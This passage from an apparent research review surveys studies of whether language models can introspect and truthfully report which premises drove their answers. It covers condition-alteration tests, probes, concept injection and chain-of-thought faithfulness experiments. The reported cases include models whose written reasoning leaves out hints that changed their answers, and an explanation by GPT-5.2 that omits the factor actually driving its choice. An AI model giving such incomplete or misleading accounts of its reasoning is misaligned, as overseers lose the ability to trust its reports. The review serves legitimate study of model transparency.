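Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged self-access. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would count someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports having a fever as introspecting. They require a process more reliable than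 any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a model that finds its premises by rereading its solution isn't introspecting.

Song and colleagues applied their definition to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's from its sentence, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

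The same comparison would work well for lists of conditions, but the negative result may not apply to them. The network processes the conditions in a problem, whereas it has no direct way to detect the temperature setting, which software applies to its output.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) use a different outsider, a stronger model given the first model's training data. They say that the first model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and the stronger model, asked the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't qualify, and neither does a list of the conditions a problem needs, because many models could work these out.

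Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A language model uses its internal states for everything it does, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, which isn't usually called introspection. In their view, a report counts as introspection only if it comes from something in the model that represents the model's own processing. This requirement matters for deciding whether to call the skill self-monitoring, but it matters less to someone checking an answer, who needs only an accurate list of the premises the model relied on.

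### Reports of what drove a decision

The experiments most relevant to reports of premises ask models which factors influenced a decision. Singh and colleagues consider one by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result. It resembles the study of rental homes by Morris and colleagues described earlier. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of imaginary people. The choices were between items such as condos or refrigerators, and each item had five attributes. They gave each person random preferences, which they never stated in the training examples.

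The models then made new choices for the same people and, in separate conversations, reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that explained the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For untrained models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't account for the trained models' accuracy. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choices.

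However, these reports describe lasting preferences, which a model could have stored as facts about itself during training. They don't show that a model can identify what mattered in one particular choice. For word problems, a model might similarly have stored only the fact that it usually takes the shortest route. It would then list conditions 1 and 2 every time in the two-route problem.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help others predict their decisions. Eighteen models made judgments from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave, and explained them. Five models then predicted how each of the 18 would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which of the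 18 had written it.

To test whether the explanations contained information that only the model itself had, Mayne and colleagues replaced some of them with explanations by models from other families that had made the same judgment. The replacements were almost as helpful: for the Claude models, their own explanations eliminated 30.2% of the errors and the replacements eliminated 28.0%. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma models to 4.3 for GPT-5 models. Explanations by other models with access only to the case and the judgment therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

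The remaining advantage is evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model has a record of its decision, because a model that analyses a case again will tend to weigh the details as it did before. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the explanation or the answer came first, and an explanation written first can't be a memory of how the model reached its answer.

Some explanations also left out a factor that influenced the answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. In the list test's terms, the pedestrians' sex influenced the answer but was missing from the report. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

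Training can improve reports of this kind. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to report, among other things, which parts of their input had affected an answer, and found that the models explained themselves better than other models could explain them. Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them.

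### Self-prediction and knowledge of language

Other studies ask models to predict their own behavior rather than report their premises. The best-known positive result comes from Binder and colleagues, who asked models to predict details such as the second character of their reply to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

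Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same facts about the first model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. But they couldn't get models to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories.

They suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would reply and then using that reply to answer the question. This would be privileged access without memory of an earlier run. In a list test, such a model would reconstruct its usual way of solving the problem. It could be more accurate than an outsider and still be wrong whenever the earlier run was unusual. The two-route problem can be used to detect this if the model takes different routes in different runs.

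Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that similar models predict each other well, and that every model is most similar to itself. A model may therefore predict itself best without introspecting. To control for this, Song and colleagues compared each model with near-identical ones, such as versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

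One study measured which of two similar sentences a model found more probable, then asked the model which was grammatical. If models could consult their own knowledge, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a near-identical model's probabilities. Across 21 open models and 294 pairs of sentences, they didn't. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word comes next, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no correct answer.

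These experiments concern knowledge of language, so they don't show that models can't report their premises, but they weaken the positive results. Mayne and colleagues took their replacement explanations only from other model families, so similarity could account for some of the small advantage they found.

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model seemed to report on its own internal activity. Ji-An and colleagues had trained a simple classifier to detect descriptions of unethical actions from a model's internal activity. They used the classifier's output to sort the descriptions into two groups, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it label new ones. The model's accuracy was well above chance. But the groups largely matched the meaning of the descriptions, so the model could have succeeded just by judging whether the actions were unethical.

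Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment after training the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. This still defined two groups by the model's internal activity, but the groups no longer matched the meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The original experiment therefore has the same weakness as the list test, because the model could get the answer from the input. The near-chance result is less relevant to premises, since a model might be able to say which sentence it used without being able to report an arbitrary pattern in its own activity. (Singh and colleagues raise a related objection to experiments that inject a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices.)

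In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, for instance whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behavior just as well as its answers about itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people often explain their own behavior using a general theory. Larger models showed no clear sign of better self-knowledge.

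### Confidence

The evidence that models can tell when they know an answer is better, but it doesn't show that they know where the answer came from. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its performance on 90.7% of the questions. But it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know, just as a model can do well on the list test by listing every condition.

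Park and colleagues therefore also used a measure that corrects for a tendency to say yes. A score of 0 means the model can't tell what it knows, and a score of 1 is moderately good. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models through their choices instead of their reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's score. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, Ackerman found that many models were more likely to answer questions they had previously got right. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

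The Second Chance Game tests self-prediction. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier conversation, but not its answer. The tester says the answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In the control version, the tester says the answer was lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though the effect was modest. None of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the effect in the GPT models.

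A tester could adapt this approach to premises. After the model answers the two-route problem, the tester could say that condition 2 was a misprint and offer points for withdrawing the answer only if the model had relied on that condition. Analysing the problem again would lead to the same choice in every run, whereas a model that could identify which route it had taken would withdraw only the answers that had come from condition 2.

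## Changing the conditions to see what moved the answer

A tester can find the influential set, I, by changing one condition at a time. Comparing the model's list with I instead of the answer key gives a model credit for accurately reporting the conditions it relied on, even if they were the wrong ones.

### Measuring influence

The model first solves the problem and lists the conditions it used. Call its answer *a*. The tester poses the same problem again in, say, 20 new conversations and counts how often the answer differs from *a*. The tester then alters one condition, poses the altered problem in another 20 new conversations, and counts again. The influence of condition *i* is the difference between the two shares:

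influence(*i*) = P(answer ≠ *a* | condition *i* altered) − P(answer ≠ *a* | nothing altered)

The tester restores the condition and repeats the process for each of the other conditions. An influence of 1 means the model always answers *a* to the original problem and never does after the alteration. An influence near 0 means the alteration changed the answer no more often than resampling did.

Suppose the answer differs from *a* in 2 of the 20 unaltered reruns, in 19 of 20 runs with condition 1 altered, and in 3 of 20 with condition 2 altered. The influences are 0.85 and 0.05. The second has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance, and only condition 1 belongs in I.

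Testing many conditions makes false alarms more likely. If six conditions have no influence and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have some, the chance that at least one will appear influential is roughly one in four. The tester can rerun the borderline conditions, but this adds to an already large number of runs. Testing 200 problems with ten conditions each would take 44,000 runs.

### The five-condition problem, altered

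The correct answer to the five-condition problem is 16. The table shows how one change to each condition would affect the answer of a model that solves the problem correctly, one that uses D instead of B, and one that has memorised the answer.

| Altered condition | Correct route | Uses D instead of B | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A is 2, not 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 2: D is 7, not 4 | 16 | 28 | 16 |
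| 3: B is 2 more than A, not 1 more | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 4: E is 1 more than the sum of A, B and C, not equal to it | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5: C is 6 times B, not 4 times | 24 | 24 | 16 |

Suppose the model lists conditions 1, 3 and 5. If its answer changes from 16 to 28 when D becomes 7, it relied on condition 2 without reporting it. If its answer stays at 16 when A becomes 2, that counts against its claim to have used condition 1. The unchanged answer doesn't show what the model did instead, but the other rows can help narrow it down.

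The value of the new answer also matters. Multiplying D by 4 would give 28, but none of these routes gives 15, so an answer of 15 is more likely to be a slip. The tester should therefore record how often the model gives the predicted answer as well as how often its answer changes.

Slips matter most with weak models. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) altered one number at a time in GSM8K problems and used LLaMA-2-7B-chat's written solution to each original problem to predict its answer to the altered one. Even when the original solution was correct, the prediction failed 45.5% of the time. But the model answered only 28.6% of the altered problems correctly, so a failed prediction often meant only that it had made a new mistake.

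Hegde also set rules for choosing alterations. For example, the new number must not match another number in the problem, and a whole-number answer must stay whole. Tests on GSM-DC should also avoid changing a number by 5, because its arithmetic is modulo 5 and the change would have no effect. A tester who changed D from 4 to 9 would learn nothing.

The influence measure describes what a model tends to do over many runs, but the model's list describes a single run. Suppose the model uses B in 70% of runs and D in the other 30%. Changing A then changes the answer in 70% of runs, and changing D changes it in 30%, so both conditions are influential. If the model accurately lists 1, 3 and 5 after some runs and 2 and 5 after others, every list will look incomplete compared with I.

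The tester can instead ask for a list after each of many runs and check whether condition 2 appears in about 30% of the lists. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a similar comparison for written explanations. It estimates how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer and how often the model's explanations imply such an effect, then measures how well the two agree. Such comparisons can show that a model's reports are right on average, but not that each report matches its own run.

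### Why altering usually beats deleting

Deleting a condition is simpler than altering it, but the result is often harder to interpret. Without "A is 3", the five-condition problem has no answer. The model might point this out, guess, or assume a value, and none of these responses shows how it used the condition when it was present. GSM-DC's rule is that anything not mentioned does not exist. Under that rule, A would become 0 and C would become 4, so deleting the condition would have the same effect as changing its value to 0.

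*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that added unsupported premises to GSM8K problems. Whether models checked the problem depended strongly on whether they could use the added premise. A model may therefore calculate as usual with an altered number but question the problem when a number is missing.

Altering a value also forces the model to choose between two specific answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this to test whether models given retrieved passages take their answers from them. They replaced a number, such as a year, wherever it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that repeated the old number had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory.

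Abbas and colleagues then tested whether deletion could show if an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They removed one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. Given one answer from each source, this method told them apart only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that deletion weakens the support for every possible answer, so it doesn't reveal where the original answer came from.

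Deletion is particularly misleading when a problem has two routes to the answer, because a model that loses one can switch to the other. The deleted condition then seems to have had no influence, even if the model had used it. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this in long documents that repeat a fact. For 41% to 56% of the items tested, hiding only the region marked as the source made that region seem unnecessary, although hiding every copy of the fact changed the answer.

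Changing a condition on one of the two routes makes the routes disagree, so the new answer can show which one the model follows. However, the model may detect the contradiction. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested, gave both numbers and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases, while the smaller models almost never did.

Copies of the original information left elsewhere in the context can also spoil an alteration. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. Leaving the titles unchanged roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. In the list test, the model's earlier solution contains the old numbers, so each altered problem needs a new conversation.

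### Comparing influence with the model's report

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) directly compared what influenced models' answers with what the models reported using, although each model had only one piece of information to report. Eleven leading models answered questions about trivia and common misconceptions after a user had suggested an answer. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or saying "none".

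The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as having no influence if the model had rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and crediting 23% of the others. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it acknowledged and the share of other suggestions it left out. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 50% on this measure. The eleven models scored between 50%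 and 66%. Training on examples of this kind raised the scores of smaller models.

This measure treats a suggestion as having no influence if it only raises the model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway. That suits a user who wants to know whether the model independently agrees with them. But if the question is what the model's reasoning drew on, the measure may count an accurate report that the suggestion played a part as a mistake.

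### Removing articles from a forecast

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning changes along with its forecasts. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles related to a question, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with the probability that it is correct. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, which produced 1,303 comparisons. They ran each original and edited prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities from those runs.

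The change in reasoning is the difference in its wording with and without the article, minus the variation between runs of the original prompt. The change in probability and the change in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. In 460 comparisons, removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the original prompt.

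Some of those 107 cases may be noise, because Sarfati and colleagues didn't subtract ordinary variation from the change in probability. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points between reruns, averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time by chance, and the 460 comparisons make up the same share of the total. The real variation may be smaller, but without knowing it we can't tell how many of the 460 changes the missing article caused. Noise would also lower the correlation.

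The study could also have missed real effects. If removing an article changed the model's answer from one city to another but left the probability the same, the measure would record no change. Removing one article may also have little effect if another reports the same event.

The model disclosed its use of misleading evidence much more often. When the researchers added a fabricated article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted the article's claims and mentioned the article in 81.2% of cases. It accepted the claims without mentioning the article in only 2.5%. A striking false claim may be easier to mention than one ordinary article among several. Similarly, if a tester plants a conspicuous condition in a word problem, the model might report its use of that condition more accurately than its use of the others.

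The experiment examined the reasoning that the model wrote while forecasting. Nobody asked the model afterwards to list the articles it had used. If asked, it might have named some that its reasoning left out.

### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models that can read text and images to predict the effect of something they hadn't seen. The models identified a film's genres from its plot summary or poster, classified a function as even, odd or neither from its formula or graph, and calculated the maximum flow through a network from a table or drawing. They also answered questions about driving scenes using three of a car's six cameras.

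Each model answered from one input and predicted what it would answer if it also had the other. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the original. The table gives the median share of answers that the models predicted would change and the share that did.

| Task | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% |
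| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Even or odd functions | 0% | 7.4% |

With ten models, four tasks and two possible missing inputs per task, there were 80 combinations. In 78 of them, answers changed more often than the models predicted, and in the other two no answers changed.

The wording of the question may have encouraged low predictions. The researchers had told the models to repeat their answer if the missing input wouldn't change it, and described this as the expected response in such cases. They therefore tried four other wordings on two of the models. Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, but 68.8% of the answers actually changed. Across the 64 combinations that used the new wordings, the actual change was greater than the predicted change in 52, equal to it in 8 and smaller in 4. The wording therefore explains only part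 of the gap.

Asking for a self-report also affected the answers. On the film task, the eight open models gave different genres for about 60% of single inputs when the prompt asked for a self-report as well as an answer. Javadov and colleagues controlled for this by using the same type of prompt before and after supplying the missing input. Between 61% and 71% of the film answers still changed, compared with a predicted 9%.

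That check removes the effect of changing the instructions, but it doesn't show how much the content of the missing input mattered. If new instructions alone can change 60% of the film answers, adding any image or text might change many of them. An irrelevant input of similar length would have been a useful control. The problem is worst for films, where one extra genre counts as a change. On the maximum-flow task, the new instructions changed about 17% of the answers to single inputs, half as many as adding the missing input did.

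The researchers also showed the models a film's plot and poster together and asked what they would have answered from each one alone, which is closer to asking which premises they used. In 14% of cases, the models' claims implied that neither input alone was enough to reach their answer. When the researchers tested each input separately, this was true in 38% of cases.

### Can models get around the test?

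*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that altering inputs is an unreliable way to test language models. A model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. For example, models can still label a text as positive or negative after a tester has removed every word that expresses a feeling. An unnatural alteration may make the model refuse to answer, or give it a pattern to exploit. Models can also react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the altered content mattered.

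Experiments with real-world facts support this concern. Javadov and colleagues found that open models given only a film's title scored 60% to 93% as high as they did with its plot and poster. Abbas and colleagues found that larger alterations made models rely more on memory. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. The measured influence of a passage therefore depends partly on how plausible the altered version is.

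Stored knowledge doesn't always invalidate the test. If a model claims to have used a condition but gives the same answer after the tester alters it, the model may have relied on stored knowledge both times. In that case its claim was false, and the unchanged answer correctly counts against it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation. The test gives the wrong result when the model did use the original condition and relied on stored knowledge only because the tester altered it.

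Newly generated word problems avoid most of these difficulties. A model has no stored fact about how many supermarkets an invented campus has. The altered problem is as natural as the original, since the generator could have produced either, and it has its own correct answer. Little about it would therefore prompt a model to refuse or object. GSM-DC's problems also normally have only one way to reach the answer.

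Models can be sensitive to trivial changes even in generated problems. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully stabilise their answers either. When Javadov and colleagues ran the same 41 prompts three times at that setting, one or two answers changed each time. To measure sensitivity to wording, the tester can make a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming an unrelated quantity. If that changes the answer in 15% of runs, changing D from 4 to 7 must change it clearly more often to count as evidence that the model relied on condition 2.

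The advantages of generated problems also limit what the results show about ordinary use. People often ask models about real documents, which repeat facts and overlap with what the models already know. A model that reports its premises accurately in a generated problem may report them less accurately when it has several sources for the same fact.

Even in a generated problem, changing a condition can remove the cause of the behavior the tester wants to study. Suppose a model confuses D with B because both equal 4. If the tester changes D to 7, the two values differ, so the model may now use B and answer 16. The tester would then find no reliance on condition 2, even though the original answer came from it. Changing A to 6 as well would make B and D equal again, but then using either one would give 28. As long as B and D are equal, the tester can't tell from the answer which one the model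 used and needs evidence from the original run.

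## Comparing the report with the written reasoning and the model's internal activity

A model that confuses D with B in the five-condition problem may leave evidence of the mistake in the original run. If it writes "C is 4 times D", the mistake is visible in the text. If it writes only "4 × 4 = 16", the text doesn't show whether it used B or D, and any remaining evidence is in the network's internal activity.

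### Checking the list against the written solution

For GSM-DC, Yang and colleagues wrote a parser that reads a model's solution and checks it step by step. The parser relies on a fixed format, which the models copy from five worked examples. In each step, the model names a quantity, gives it a letter and calculates it, as in "Define B as b; so b = a + 1 = 4".

The parser compares these steps with the problem's graph. It can detect arithmetic errors, quantities defined twice, quantities that aren't in the problem, and quantities that are in the problem but aren't needed for the answer. If a model works out E while solving for C, the parser should put E in the last category.

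The same method can produce the written-use set, W. The tester looks up the sentence that states each quantity in the solution and skips any total that no sentence states. If a solution defines A, B, C and E, W contains sentences 1, 3, 4 and 5.

The tester should also record which quantities each equation refers to, as one of Yang and colleagues' sample solutions shows. The problem asks for the number of cells in the respiratory mucosa, and one step requires the number of pericytes there. The solution uses the number of muscle cells in the vocal cords instead. Both numbers happen to be 2 modulo 5, so the final answer is still right, just as when a model uses D instead of B. A list of the quantities defined wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the full solution needs both of them. (The parser's printed output has a fault of its own. It flags the vocal-cord cells as not required, although the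 printed problem requires them. Anyone reusing the parser should first test it on solutions with known errors.)

Li and colleagues score the list against the needed set, G, without using the written solution. The table shows how five of the invented runs would score against W instead.

| Invented run | W | Reported list | F1 against G | F1 against W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out E and lists condition 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.86 | 1 |
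| Works out E but doesn't list condition 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Writes that C is 4 times D and lists that route | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Multiplies D by 4 silently and lists the needed conditions | none | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Has memorised the answer but writes normal working | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the list with W gives full marks to the two models that accurately report an unneeded condition. It also detects when a model leaves its detour out of the list. But the score of 0 in the fourth row means little, because a model that writes no reasoning would get 0 even if it truthfully listed conditions 2 and 5. Testers should leave such runs unscored. The memorised answer passes both comparisons.

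Most models write free-form solutions unless the prompt gives them a format. A person or another model then has to label which conditions each solution mentions, and their labels may differ on whether a bare number or a shortened name counts. The labeling also needs a rule for conditions that a solution mentions only to dismiss, as in "Condition 2 is irrelevant."

### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

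Even a perfect reading of the solution reveals only the influences the model wrote down. The hint experiments mentioned earlier measure how often the chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the biases shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

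*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

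| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

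Some of the changed answers may have been due to chance, because Young compared only one run with the hint and one without. A sixth kind of hint, which contained no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the options, gives a rough estimate of this number. Answers switched to the wrong option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. The same number of chance switches would be a small share of the changes in most rows of the table, but about 29% of the 650 in the first row. If 186 of those 650 were due to chance and the models rightly didn't mention the hint in those runs, they acknowledged about 50% of the hints that influenced them.

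The results also depend on how the reasoning is judged. The percentages above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Many models probably mentioned the professor but defended the answer on other grounds. Someone checking a list of premises must also choose whether to count every mention of a premise or only statements that the answer relied on it.

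Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possibly an update to the model.

By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know, but a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway, because the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to explain what had influenced them. The gap matters for the list test when the software deletes the reasoning before the tester asks for the list, because the remaining text will often not mention the hint.

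These experiments probably exaggerate how much is missing from the working in a long word problem. A hint supplies the whole answer, so a model can adopt it and write an independent justification, whereas a number in a word problem usually has to appear in the working for the calculation to make sense. However, Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat conditions like hints, they may be more likely to mention a misleading condition than a helpful one.

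### When the model settles on its answer

A chain of thought can also include conditions that the model brought in too late to affect its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured when a model's answer stops changing. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately.

The answer of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words). Stopping the reasoning when a simple classifier predicted that the answer had settled saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

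The average combines very different results across tasks. Qwen3-4B kept its first answer through the whole chain of thought 97.7% of the time when choosing a software tool, 58.6% of the time on multiple-choice questions, and 19.4% of the time on mathematics problems with numerical answers. GPT-OSS-20B, at medium reasoning effort, kept its first answer on 8% of the numerical problems. Written reasoning therefore seems to affect the answer more in problems like GSM-DC's than in the multiple-choice questions that hint experiments use. But even on numerical problems, when Qwen3-4B's answer changed, about 43% of the reasoning came after the last change.

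A tester can use this method to refine W. Suppose the model finds that C is 16 and then works out E. If it would have answered 16 before it mentioned condition 4, that later step didn't produce the answer, though it may have served as a check.

If the model can answer 16 before writing anything, the whole written solution may explain a result it had already calculated. Current models can probably do this with the five-condition problem. If a model answers a longer problem wrongly until it has written most of the steps, the tester has good reason to trust W, because the model evidently needed those steps to reach its answer.

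### What the network works out before it writes

When a model calculates without writing out its steps, researchers can look for traces of the calculation in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form.

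Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to problems from iGSM, the forerunner of GSM-DC. They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on these problems, paired with solutions that included only the needed steps. The models solved about 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated an unneeded quantity. To avoid unneeded quantities, a model has to determine which ones it needs before it writes them down.

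The researchers stopped the model after the question, before it wrote any of the solution. They added the name of one quantity and trained a probe to predict whether the solution needed it. The model hadn't been trained on inputs with a bare name in that position, so they also trained a small adjustment to how it read its input. To check that the probe wasn't solving the problem itself, they tried the same procedure on a network with random weights, where the probe did much worse.

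For one of the models, the probe was correct for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations, the most in its training data, and for 94.7% in problems with 23. In a 20-layer model, early layers identified the needed quantities closest to the one in the question, and later layers identified those further back. The network therefore seems to work backwards from the question, layer by layer.

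The models also computed dependencies they didn't need. Before the question appeared, a probe was about 99% accurate at detecting whether one quantity depended on another. Always answering "no" would have been right 83% of the time, but the probe was also about 99% accurate when the correct answer was "yes". It was equally accurate for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant to the question.

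In the five-condition problem, a network like this would represent the fact that E depends on C, even though the question asks only for C. Information from condition 4 would then be present in the activations without affecting the answer. If "used" meant that the network had processed a condition, almost every condition would count as used and the list would be pointless. A successful probe shows only that information is present. To show that the answer depends on it, a researcher has to alter the condition or the activations.

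Ye and colleagues generated problems and then replaced the question with one about a different quantity. On these problems, the models sometimes reached the right answer but also calculated a quantity they didn't need. In one set of 332 such calculations, the probe had marked the unneeded quantity as needed in 227 cases (68%). In the other sets, the share ranged from 51% to 84%. Many of the unneeded calculations therefore began as errors in the model's internal plan, before it wrote its first step.

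A tester could check whether a model's list reflects these errors. If the probe marks E as needed and the model then lists condition 4, the list matches the network's plan better than it matches the answer key. But this wouldn't prove that the model remembered its plan, because it might make the same mistake when analyzing the problem again.

It isn't clear how well these findings apply to current models. Ye and colleagues used very small networks trained only on this type of problem. Models with extended reasoning can plan in writing, and the researchers note that this reduces the need for silent planning. They saw GPT-4 and GPT-4o calculate unneeded quantities too, but had no access to those models' activations. Similar probes could be trained on GSM-DC problems using a model with public weights.

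### Can a model report its internal activity?

A model may not be able to report information that researchers can read from its activations with a probe. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting a concept into a model's activations and checking whether the model reported it. In this method, called concept injection, the experimenter first records the model's activations when a prompt mentions a word such as "bread", then subtracts the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. The experimenter then adds this pattern to the activations while the model is doing something else.

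Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the models noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to recognize an injected concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

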